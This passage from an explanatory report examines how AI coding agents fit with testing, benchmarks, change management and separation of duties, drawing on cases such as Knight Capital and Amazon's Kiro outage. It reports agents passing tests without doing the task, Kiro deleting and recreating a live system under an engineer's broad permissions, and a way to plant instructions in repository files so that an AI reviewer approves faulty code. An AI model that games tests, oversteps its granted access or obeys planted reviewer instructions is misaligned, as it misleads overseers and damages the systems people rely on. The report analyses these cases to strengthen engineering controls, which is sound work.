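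One comparison favors the agents, showing that a language model can write a good test once someone has explained the failure, which is more useful after an incident than before one. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026), whose full title describes such tests as no weaker than human-written ones, cites the comparison, which used real Python bugs. The model's tests detected 69 percent of the faults and the projects' existing tests detected 17.2 percent, but the model had the bug report and the fix, while the existing tests were written before anyone knew about the bug.

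Companies can also discard weak tests automatically. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes Meta's TestGen-LLM system, which recommended a generated test to engineers only after it had passed a series of checks. In a trial on Instagram's code, 75 percent of the generated tests built correctly, 57 percent passed reliably and 25 percent increased coverage. Engineers accepted 73 percent of the recommendations. Because the filter keeps only tests that pass on the current code, it can protect correct behavior from later changes, but it would also keep the test that expects $1.23.

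### What benchmarks reveal about tests as judges

Coding benchmarks use tests much as a release gate does, and people have rechecked some of the results. SWE-bench gives an AI model the code of an open-source project and a description of a real problem in it. The model proposes a fix without seeing the tests. To succeed, the fix must pass tests that failed before the original developers solved the problem, as well as regression tests, which check that everything else still works.

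In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers select 500 sound problems from this collection, and the result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of coding ability. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems were flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4 percent of them. That rate does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose problems that models struggled with. But the flawed problems it found, about 82, make up 16 percent of the 500, not counting any among the problems it did not audit.

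In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One test for the programming tool Pylint imported a function named `get_annotation`, so any fix that gave its function another name failed. Another 18.8 percent had tests for behavior that the description did not cover. A problem in the mathematics library SymPy described one fault, but its tests checked for three, because the original developers had fixed all three together.

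OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated analysis with a final check by a researcher flagged 200 as broken, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. In 9.4 percent of all the tasks, the fault that the engineers chose most often was low coverage, meaning that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. That was more than twice the share that the automated analysis found.

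If a test at a company wrongly rejects a developer's change, the developer notices and gets the test corrected. An agent may instead rewrite sound code to satisfy the bad test. Nobody gets an alert when a test wrongly accepts a change, so lax tests are more dangerous in a gate, even though strict ones did more damage to the benchmarks.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers, who did not know who or what had written each fix, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The adjustment was large because they accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes their projects had previously merged. Some rejections concerned style, but others involved fixes that did not solve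 the problem or broke other code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models could not revise their work after criticism, as a contributor normally would. The study is therefore better evidence of the limits of tests than of what agents can now do.

Agents also sometimes satisfy tests without doing the task, which happened in 13.8 percent of runs on the SWE-Marathon benchmark, according to Bhati.

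### The load on the gate

Automated tests don't get tired as human reviewers do, but they can produce false failures. A flaky test passes on one run and fails on the next although nobody has changed the code, perhaps because a network reply arrived late. If each of 1,000 tests fails by accident once in 10,000 runs, about one in ten runs of the whole set will have a false failure. Developers get used to rerunning the tests after a failure, and in time they may do the same when the failure is real.

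Two changes can each pass the tests alone but fail together, so a careful team queues changes and tests each one against the latest main branch just before merging it. If the tests take 30 minutes and the team checks one change at a time, it can merge 48 a day. Testing several changes as a batch is faster, but one bad change fails the whole batch, and somebody then has to find it. Agents can make these queues longer. O'Reilly reports that Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in June 2026 that CI systems can struggle to keep up as teams generate more code.

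The largest set of figures comes from CircleCI, which sells CI services. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) covers 28.7 million workflows, or automated runs of builds and tests, from September 2025. Average daily runs rose 59 percent in a year, but only 4 percent for the typical project. The typical project's runs rose 15 percent on feature branches (the separate copies where developers prepare changes) and fell 7 percent on the main branch. Only 70.8 percent of main-branch runs succeeded, the lowest rate in more than five years. In a follow-up with data from March 2026, CircleCI (2026) found some recovery, as 76.7 percent of main-branch runs succeeded and main-branch activity was about the same as a year earlier.

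CircleCI attributes the change to AI, but its count of runs does not separate agents' changes from people's. A failed run may also mean that the gate caught a fault. CircleCI's claim that one team in 20 has learned to ship much more code with AI is even weaker. Bowley pointed out in *More code, less delivery* that the average run in that top group lasted six seconds, which is hardly enough time to build and test a substantial program.

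In the March data, a typical change went through about five test runs, four on its feature branch and one on main, and used 13 percent more computing than a year earlier. CircleCI estimates that a 50-developer team using AI agents spends $25 on each shipped change, $3 for test machines and $22 for the AI model. The model costs that much largely because the agent has to reload the project each time a slow test run returns a failure. At 3,000 changes a month, the total is $900,000 a year. CircleCI uses this estimate to sell a faster service, and actual costs vary widely.

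A team can spend less on testing by running only the tests that seem relevant to each change, but someone has to decide which tests those are. At the shop, a rule to run only the checkout tests after a change to the checkout code would have left refunds untested.

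## Change management: approving, releasing and undoing changes

A fault that the reviewer and the tests both miss does no harm until customers use the new version. Change management governs the release of that version and any decision to undo it.

### How a change reaches customers

The procedure starts with a request, which describes the change, the systems it affects and how to undo it. In many software teams, the pull request serves this purpose. ITIL, a widely used guide to running IT services, distinguishes three kinds of change. A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as renewing a security certificate, and managers approve each type once, in advance. A normal change needs its own assessment and approval. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, gets faster approval and often a fuller review afterwards. The sales-tax correction at the online shop would be a normal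 change because it alters what customers pay.

Once a change is approved, a staged release is safer than switching every customer to the new version at once. Perhaps 5 percent of customers get the new version first, and staff or monitoring software compare that group's errors and completed orders with everyone else's. If the figures look normal, the shop raises the share in steps; otherwise it rolls back, returning the group to the old version.

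Staged release limits the damage from faults that nobody predicted, but the first small group of users may never run into them. If a fault affects one order in 1,000 and the first group places 1,000 orders in a day, there is about a 37 percent chance that none of those orders goes wrong. A fault in refunds could stay hidden for weeks, until customers start returning goods. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts a larger example from Microsoft's initial report on its outage of November 13, 2026. In July the company had shipped a fix to the servers in front of Microsoft 365, with a bug that locked them up only under a certain type of load. The bug ran worldwide for more than three months before the outage. Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with it.

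Rolling back restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one did. The shop would still owe money to customers it had overcharged. If the new version had also changed how the shop stores its orders, the old version might not be able to read them. A team therefore needs to know before the release that the old version will still work.

### Who approves a release

Large organizations have traditionally sent changes to a change advisory board (CAB), a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that made the change. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, some companies set up these boards to comply with regulation and others after a run of failed releases. Alternatively, a teammate approves the change on the team's code-hosting site, and an automated pipeline then tests and releases it.

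The main evidence against boards comes from DORA, a research program that surveys people who build and run software. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, analyzed its surveys from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and restored service more slowly after a failure, but their changes failed about as often as other teams' did. DORA's 2019 report again found that outside approval slowed delivery, and it found no evidence that more formal external review led to fewer failed changes. It also found support for the idea that boards might do harm because slow approval leads teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier than small ones.

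These are correlations in what people said about their own organizations. If companies tend to create boards after a run of failures, boards could be reducing failures even where the failure rate looks ordinary. The finding about delay is harder to explain away, because waiting for a board takes time. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes findings by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that boards at financial firms approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards did not reject a single change during 2019. Teams may prepare more carefully when they expect to face a board, but a company has little reason to think its board catches faults if the board never rejects a change.

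None of this counts against change management in general. *The New Change Management*, by the analyst firm Forrester, reports that effective change management correlated with better availability, and that this was one of the strongest correlations in the firm's research. Sending every change to a board regardless of risk had no such correlation. DORA still sees a role for boards in coordinating teams and weighing business risk against speed, but it objects that people far from a change may not understand what it will do.

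Some practitioners would rely on the approver even less. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe argues that the pipeline, not the person who clicks "approve", provides the assurance. He recommends writing release standards as rules that software checks on every release. His employer, Octopus Deploy, sells release software, but his argument suits agents well because such rules apply equally to changes by people and agents. Like tests, the rules cover only what somebody thought to write down.

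### What DORA finds about AI use

Large batches matter more when AI makes code quick to write. *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed* summarizes DORA's latest two reports. In the 2024 report, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 7.2 percent fall in delivery stability and a 1.5 percent fall in throughput, the rate at which teams deliver changes. DORA attributed the loss of stability to larger batches. More than 39,000 people took part, but the analysis of AI used data from only about 3,000 of them.

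The 2025 report, based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people that summer, found that teams using more AI delivered more, the reverse of the earlier finding, but their releases were still less stable. DORA changed its units between the two years, so the reports don't show whether the link with instability has weakened. DORA's explanation for the instability is that faster coding exposes weak testing and slow feedback later in the process. About 40 percent of respondents belonged to groups that combined high throughput with high stability, so working faster does not always make releases less stable.

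Both reports rely on self-reported answers and predate the agents now in use. Records from companies' own systems would be better evidence, but they conflict. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, reported in July 2025 that heavier AI use had not changed the share of releases that failed. Bristowe credits Faros with a finding that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent. Developers using AI in the July study merged 98 percent more pull requests, so even an unchanged failure rate would mean nearly twice as many failures.

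### Knight Capital's release

A badly managed release can do great damage without any AI involved. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital made millions of unintended trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

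Knight was updating the software that sent customers' orders to the stock exchanges, because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new trading program that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on a feature named Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still switched on Power Peg.

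Before the market opened, Knight received 212 customer orders that Power Peg later processed. Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges long after it had filled those 212, and Knight traded 397 million shares.

Knight had released the code in stages, a few servers at a time from July 27. But the exchange's program did not begin until August 1, so probably no live order used the flag before then. A staged release reveals a fault only if somebody uses the new feature during the early stages.

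The SEC found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the release, and concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the losses. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set these emails up as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account passed it. Employees had to watch for this on a screen that did not show the limits.

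The rollback made things worse. While the system was still trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, so the old code there responded to the flag and started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first the SEC had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC press release, 2013). Unlike a licensing board, the SEC acted against the firm and did not name the technician. It required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how the firm developed and released software.

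### Which steps an agent can take

Agents can write the change request and list every file they changed and every system that uses those files, which a hurried developer may skip. Letting the requester choose the class of change is risky, because an agent told to finish a task quickly might label a normal change as standard and so avoid approval. People do this too, so a company is safer if fixed rules or a separate program choose the class, as when Meta scores the risk of each code change. Whether an agent may also approve the change is a question of separation of duties.

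Many companies already use software to release changes. A pipeline that copies code to eight servers and then checks all eight would have caught Knight's mistake without any AI. Ordinary automation can also fail badly. In October 2025, an outage spread through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, after the automated system that manages internet addresses erased the address of an AWS database service. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, attributes the outage to a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. The disruption lasted 15 hours and affected Snapchat and Venmo, among others, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

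Engineers can test a fixed release script in advance and expect it to take the same steps every time. An agent may choose different steps each time, which helps with an unfamiliar problem but is a drawback in a routine release. So it makes more sense to let an agent start the release pipeline than to let it perform the release steps itself.

Agents are better suited to watching a release. An agent could have read all 97 of Knight's emails as they arrived and linked them to the code that staff had just installed. But reading them would not have been enough, because the losses continued even after senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened, while others searched for the cause. The firm needed a person or program with authority to stop trading before anyone understood the fault. A company could give an agent that narrow power, along with permission to return to a version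 that engineers have already confirmed is safe. Letting the agent devise its own repair on a live system is much riskier, because a wrong diagnosis can spread the failure, as the staff's did at Knight.

### Amazon's Kiro incident

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to a live system. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the agent chose to delete the system and rebuild it, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times, which reported the episode in February 2026, also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

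According to employees cited in Futurism's *Internal Saboteur*, AWS treated the tools as an extension of the human operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers did not get a second person's approval in either case, although that was the usual practice.

Amazon called the cause user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was to blame. It said the interruption affected one service, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon's published statement called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but the company told Reuters only that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, as The Decoder notes. Both statements can be true if something went wrong inside the company without reaching customers.

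Amazon and its employees agree that the agent could do whatever the engineer could do, which is the most important fact for change management. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. This is true of the access controls, since an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. But companies often give experienced staff wide permissions because they trust them to know when to stop and ask. An agent working through an engineer's account gets those permissions without having earned that trust.

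Amazon did have a safeguard on each action, since Kiro asks for authorization by default, as Engadget reported. Such requests protect a system only while the person reads them. In June 2026 Amazon's top security engineer said that human approval of AI actions breaks down under repetition and that "humans are not terribly consistent" (Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that reviewers approved agents' pull requests at rising rates, although those reviewers might also have been responding to better code.

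After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access, meaning access to the systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that the company had not explained who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered an agent's access. The second question matters because a colleague could approve an engineer's access, and an agent could then work through that engineer's account without anyone else examining what it was about to do.

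A stronger remedy would give the agent its own account, with permission to propose changes but not to alter the live system, so that all its changes have to go through the pipeline. Companies usually keep some way to bypass the pipeline in emergencies, when waiting for tests could prolong an outage. Engineers under pressure to restore service are likely to hand the problem to a fast agent, so it is most important for a company to decide what an agent may do with emergency access. DORA advises making the normal procedure fast enough to use in an emergency, which would remove much of the reason for a bypass.

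### The reported rule on senior sign-off

Four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in a single week in March 2026, and one locked customers out of checkout for about six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The outage tracker Downdetector received more than 22,000 reports of problems that month (Fortune, 2026). An internal document for a meeting about the incidents originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

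The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* repeated the claim, but both relied on its report, so they do not confirm it independently.

Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims. According to the company, none of the incidents had involved code written by AI, and only one had involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had allowed the engineer's error to spread further than it should have.

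Other internal documents describe a different measure. Business Insider reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced temporary rules to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important retail systems. According to NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, the rules covered about 335 systems for 90 days and required two reviewers for each change. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists ordering and payments among those systems. If the rules applied to every change in those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it, Amazon could truthfully deny that it had a special requirement for AI users while still reviewing their work more strictly. That reading fits both accounts, but Amazon has not confirmed it.

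DORA warns companies against answering failures with more approvals, because delays encourage larger batches, which lead to more failures. The reported reset avoids part of that problem, since it was temporary and limited to critical systems, and its reviewers could be teammates instead of an outside board. A rule based on seniority would instead resemble responsible charge in engineering, with an experienced person answering for the work of less experienced ones, and would give more review work to the few people best able to do it. Amazon's expectations of its staff have also shifted. Engadget reported in February that leaders had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that by November the company had revised its guidelines for engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use.

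Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes might not have prevented the incidents that prompted the discussion. Amazon says the engineer who followed the bad advice submitted no AI-written code for a senior colleague to flag. The change behind the long outage of March 5 reportedly skipped the company's formal approval process, so an extra approver would not have seen it.

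## Separation of duties: who may approve an agent's change

After the Kiro outage, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems but did not explain who counted as a peer. Who should count depends on why a company wants a second party. Separation of duties comes from accounting, where a clerk may both prepare payment vouchers and issue checks, but may not issue a check for a voucher he or she prepared. This rule gives someone else a chance to notice a wrong amount, and it means a clerk who invents a supplier needs an accomplice to steal the money.

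David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought separation of duties into computer security in 1987. They argued that military systems mainly need to keep secrets, while businesses mainly need to protect their records against fraud and error. Their paper led to a workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* describes the participants' first steps toward a model of information integrity. Two employees can still defeat the rule by colluding, but it works fairly well because a dishonest employee has to approach a colleague who may refuse or report the request.

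### What the rules require

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. A faulty or dishonest change to a billing program can misstate a company's accounts, so auditors commonly check that a developer cannot write and release such a change alone. The act sets a general duty and does not mention code review, so a company can argue that a new arrangement with agents satisfies that duty, and its auditor can disagree.

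The rules for payment cards are more specific. A business that handles card data, as the online shop might, must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). Its clause on manual code reviews, reproduced in WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, requires reviewers to be "individuals other than the originating code author" who know secure coding and review techniques. Management must also approve the change before release.

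Those conditions apply only if the company reviews code manually. The standard allows manual reviews, automated ones or a combination, according to WithPCI. The council probably had security scanners in mind, but an AI reviewer fits the wording too, so a company that used only an AI reviewer would not need a second person under this clause. Under another requirement, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.4*, it would still have to keep development roles apart from roles on live systems so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". Small teams whose members hold several roles may use additional procedures instead.

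SLSA's *Source*, part of a voluntary security standard called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, has the most explicit rule about people. Its fourth and highest level is for organizations that want strong protection against one person altering their software. At that level, changes to a protected branch, such as the main branch, must be "agreed to by two or more trusted persons prior to submission". A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. They must agree to the final version, including any edits made during review.

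### Whether a developer and an agent are two parties

Suppose a developer at the shop asks an agent to correct the refund calculation, reads the result and approves it. Under the payment card standard, whether this is allowed depends on who the "originating code author" is. If it is the agent, the developer is a different individual and may review the code. If the agent is a tool, like a text editor, the developer is the author and needs a colleague to review it. The second reading is more natural, because the council's wording contrasts the author with other "individuals". But the current text dates from June 2024 and does not provide for an author that is not a person.

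SLSA avoids this ambiguity by requiring two people to agree to a change, whichever account the agent uses. If the agent uploads its code through the developer's account, the developer is the uploader and another person must review the change. If the agent has its own account, the uploader is not a trusted person, so two people must review the change, one of whom could be the developer.

SLSA lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot", which is automation with authority to act in explicitly defined contexts, provided nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or code. The examples are programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the outside software that a project uses. A general coding agent fits this exemption badly because the developer decides what the agent writes, even without being able to alter its program. An organization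 could reasonably exempt an agent that does one narrow job, such as updating version numbers, but exempting an agent that takes any request would let one person change anything without another person's approval.

The rule's purpose also supports treating the developer and the agent as one party, at least for fraud. Suppose the developer wants to round refunds down and send the leftover fractions of a cent to a private account. A human colleague asked to write that code might refuse or tell a manager. An agent might also refuse an openly dishonest request, but the developer could divide the work into tasks that look harmless and approve the combined result. The shop has no control over how the agent's maker trained it to respond.

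A developer and the agent they instruct come closer to counting as two people when the aim is to catch honest mistakes. The agent may handle a case the developer never considered, and the developer may spot a slip in the agent's code. But the developer is still likely to miss anything they left out of the instructions, so a colleague is a better reviewer.

P-SSCRM's *P.4.1 Security code review*, part of a framework for managing software supply chain risks, calls for peer review of AI-generated code as well as code that an organization's own developers write. It treats manual review by another programmer as essential for finding deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and automated tools as a supplement.

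### How GitHub counts the requester's approval

GitHub treats the person who gives its Copilot agent a task much like the author of the resulting code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, that person's approval does not count toward the project's required approvals, so someone else has to approve the pull request. The agent cannot approve or merge its own work. When Copilot runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes its pull requests to the person who set up the schedule, who cannot approve them.

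These restrictions matter only in projects that require approvals. In other projects, the person who requested the change can merge the agent's work alone, whether or not they have read it. This is one way that many of the agents' pull requests that Agarwal and colleagues studied could have ended up with no independent reader.

Even where a project requires one approval for an agent's change, the colleague who gives it may be the only person who has read the code. A human author normally knows what is in the change, so with one reviewer, two people know it. But someone who asks Copilot for a change can pass the result to a colleague without opening it. SLSA handles this case better because it requires two people to review a change that an agent uploads from its own account.

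GitHub also needs a record of who instructed the agent. A reviewer can mention Copilot in a comment on a colleague's pull request and ask it to add code. GitHub records that reviewer as co-author of the new code, but the approval restriction in its documentation covers only the person who asked Copilot to create the pull request. The team should have someone else approve the addition, because the reviewer would otherwise be approving code they requested. Similarly, if a company's in-house bot has its own account and no record links it to the employee who runs it, that employee can look like an independent reviewer.

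GitHub also separates writing code from running it. By default, it treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). Automated workflows, including tests, do not run on the agent's code until a person approves them, because they may have access to passwords and other secrets. This delays the test results that the agent needs to correct its work, so in March 2026 GitHub let administrators turn off the approval requirement. Before doing so, a project should check which secrets its workflows can access.

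### Whose name is on the agent's work

An auditor can test these rules only if the records show who did what. When Copilot's agent saves a change, GitHub lists Copilot as the author and the person who requested it as co-author. GitHub also links the change to a log of the agent's session and adds a digital signature, which shows that the change came from Copilot and that nobody has altered it.

When an agent works through a developer's own account, as in *Who Approved This?*, the record names only the developer. The ban on approving one's own changes still works, because GitHub does not let account holders approve their own pull requests. The greater danger is that the agent may be able to approve other people's changes. If a developer lets an agent handle their review requests, the record will show that two people agreed to each change the agent approved, when only one did.

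The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council has addressed who is responsible for an AI system more clearly than who counts as an author. Its principles for AI in payment systems call for deployments in which the system's actions are logged and "a (human) individual held responsible for those actions". Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) applies the same idea to the assessors who check whether businesses comply. They may use AI to review documents and prepare reports, but they remain responsible for all the work.

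A practitioner's post on the blog of jPOS, a payment software project, recommends that an agent have a separate account on every system it uses, never share credentials with people, and have only the access it needs. These steps would fix the false approval records described above. The post also recommends that a person confirm every action that changes data in a live system, but Amazon's top security engineer warned that such approvals break down with repetition.

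### Whether a second AI system is an independent reviewer

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, 47 percent of respondents said their organizations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written, according to the technology news site VentureBeat (Kerner, 2026). The survey included 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, and its chief executive used the results to argue that review is now the main bottleneck.

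People still review code despite the 47 percent figure. In the same survey, 82 percent said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58 percent said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11 percent said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18 percent said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. Human approval adds little if the reviewer is mainly checking that the AI reviewer and the tests found nothing.

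In September 2026 GitHub began letting administrators count an approval from Copilot's AI review tool toward the number a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The tool is separate from Copilot's coding agent and originally only left comments. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. As with a human reviewer, new code cancels an earlier approval.

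A few days before, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own coding agent. The announcement about approvals does not specify whether Copilot may approve code that Copilot wrote. GitHub's documentation on the coding agent requires a person to review and merge the agent's draft pull requests, but does not mention approvals by Copilot's reviewer. A company that wants different parties to write and approve code should decide in its own settings whether Copilot may do both.

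### How much a second check adds

The value of a second check depends mostly on whether it catches what the first one missed. Suppose a group of changes contains 100 defects, of which tests catch 80 and a reviewer catches 60. If the reviewer is as likely to catch a defect the tests missed as any other, the reviewer catches 12 of the remaining 20 and 8 escape. If all 60 are defects the tests also caught, 20 escape and the review has added nothing.

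If the reviewer catches a share *c* of the tests' 20 misses, 20 × (1 − *c*) escape.

| Overlap between review and tests | *c* | Defects that escape, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Review misses everything the tests missed | 0 | 20 |
| Review shares many of the tests' blind spots | 0.3 | 14 |
| Review's misses are independent of the tests' | 0.6 | 8 |
| Review catches everything the tests missed | 1 | 0 |

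A reviewer that finds fewer defects overall can be more useful if it finds more of the ones that tests miss. If there are 100 defects and the tests miss 20, a reviewer that catches 30 of the 100, including 10 of those 20, leaves 10 undetected. One that catches 60, but only 2 of those 20, leaves 18. A vendor's count of the bugs its reviewer finds is therefore of limited use to a company unless the vendor also reports which bugs they were.

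The same reasoning applies to a third check. Suppose 8 defects remain after tests and an independent human review, and the company adds an AI reviewer that also catches 60 percent of defects. If its misses are unrelated to theirs, about 3 defects remain. If it misses the same defects they did, all 8 remain. Running the same model twice probably gives a result between these, since the second run can notice something the first missed but has the same training.

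This arithmetic does not apply to fraud, because a dishonest author chooses a defect that the checks are likely to miss. Someone with access to the AI reviewer can also keep altering and resubmitting a change until the reviewer stops objecting. A human colleague would probably become suspicious after a few attempts.

### Where the errors overlap

Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, note that AI reviewers often examine code from an agent made by the same provider. This is a reasonable concern, because a model that misunderstood the state's tax rule when it wrote the code is likely to misunderstand it again as a reviewer. The closest evidence so far is the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, in which models' tests caught fewer faults when the models could see their own faulty code. However, that experiment covered testing rather than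 review, and a reviewer has to see the code.

Research outside software gives some support to the concern. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, cite a study by Baumann and colleagues in which AI reviewers of academic papers gave more uniform evaluations than human reviewers did, and superficial rewriting with AI could manipulate the scores. They also cite a study in which language models that screened job applicants consistently preferred machine-written résumés to human-written ones. If AI reviewers of code have similar preferences, they would be most lenient with machine-written code, which most needs a skeptical reader. Reviewing code differs from ranking résumés, though, because a reviewer can run the code and see whether it works.

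Two different models can also make the same error because they read the same instructions. Many projects keep a file named AGENTS.md that tells coding agents how the program works and which conventions to follow. GitHub says Copilot's reviewer also reads this file, along with files that projects write for Claude and Gemini. If the shop's file wrongly stated that sales tax should be rounded on each item, an agent could write code that does this, and a reviewing model from another company could approve it because it matched the instructions.

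Whoever submits a change can even rewrite those instructions. In July 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's reviewer would read them from the branch under review instead of the branch it would merge into. This lets developers test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a developer or an agent submit faulty code with a sentence telling the reviewer that the behavior is intentional. SLSA requires that nobody be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code unilaterally. A reviewer that takes instructions from the submitter falls short of the spirit of that condition, even though its code stays the same. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes can exclude the instruction files from the paths it may approve, which should leave any edit to them for a person to check.

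### What AI reviewers' comments are worth

A 2025 survey of 609 developers by Qodo, which sells an AI review tool, found that 81 percent of those who used AI review saw quality improve. Qodo also reported that 80 percent of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was on. The lack of comments could mean that the AI had already found the problems or that people had stopped looking.

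Chowdhury and colleagues grouped pull requests from a public collection of agents' work by who had commented on them. Projects merged 127 of the 281 (45.2 percent) on which only automated reviewers had commented, and 804 of the 1,176 (68.4 percent) on which only people had. Merge rates for pull requests with both kinds of reviewer were between 61 and 68 percent. The researchers concluded that automated reviewers should not replace people. But maintainers may ignore a pull request they do not want, leaving only automated comments on it, so the gap in merge rates probably reflects people's interest in a change at least as much as the quality of the review.

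They also measured how many of the automated comments were useful. They counted a comment as signal if it contained words associated with serious problems, such as crashes, security vulnerabilities or poor performance, and as noise otherwise. Two researchers then checked the matches by hand. Of 98 pull requests that projects had closed without merging, 60.2 percent had reviews in which signal made up 30 percent or less of the comments. Twelve of the 13 reviewers averaged below 60 percent signal, and Copilot averaged 19.8 percent on 24 pull requests.

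These numbers are weak evidence that noise led projects to abandon the changes, because the researchers did not measure noise on merged changes. A keyword count is also a rough test, since a comment pointing out that refunds use a different rounding method would matter a great deal to the shop but might contain none of the keywords. Some of the 13 reviewers were conventional security scanners, and the AI tools have changed since the researchers collected the comments.

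How often code authors act on a review comment is a more direct measure of its value. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a large earlier analysis in which authors addressed 60 percent of human comments but only 0.9 to 19.2 percent of those from automated reviewers, depending on the tool. Authors may have dismissed some good advice because it came from a machine. Even so, a reviewer whose comments people mostly ignore is a weak control unless it can block merges, and if it blocks them over unimportant points, teams will soon remove its authority to do so.

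Copilot's reviewer also cannot discuss a change. People can reply to its comments, but according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot does not see the replies. If the author explains why a strange-looking line is correct, a colleague could use the explanation or find the flaw in it, but Copilot may repeat the same comment on its next review.

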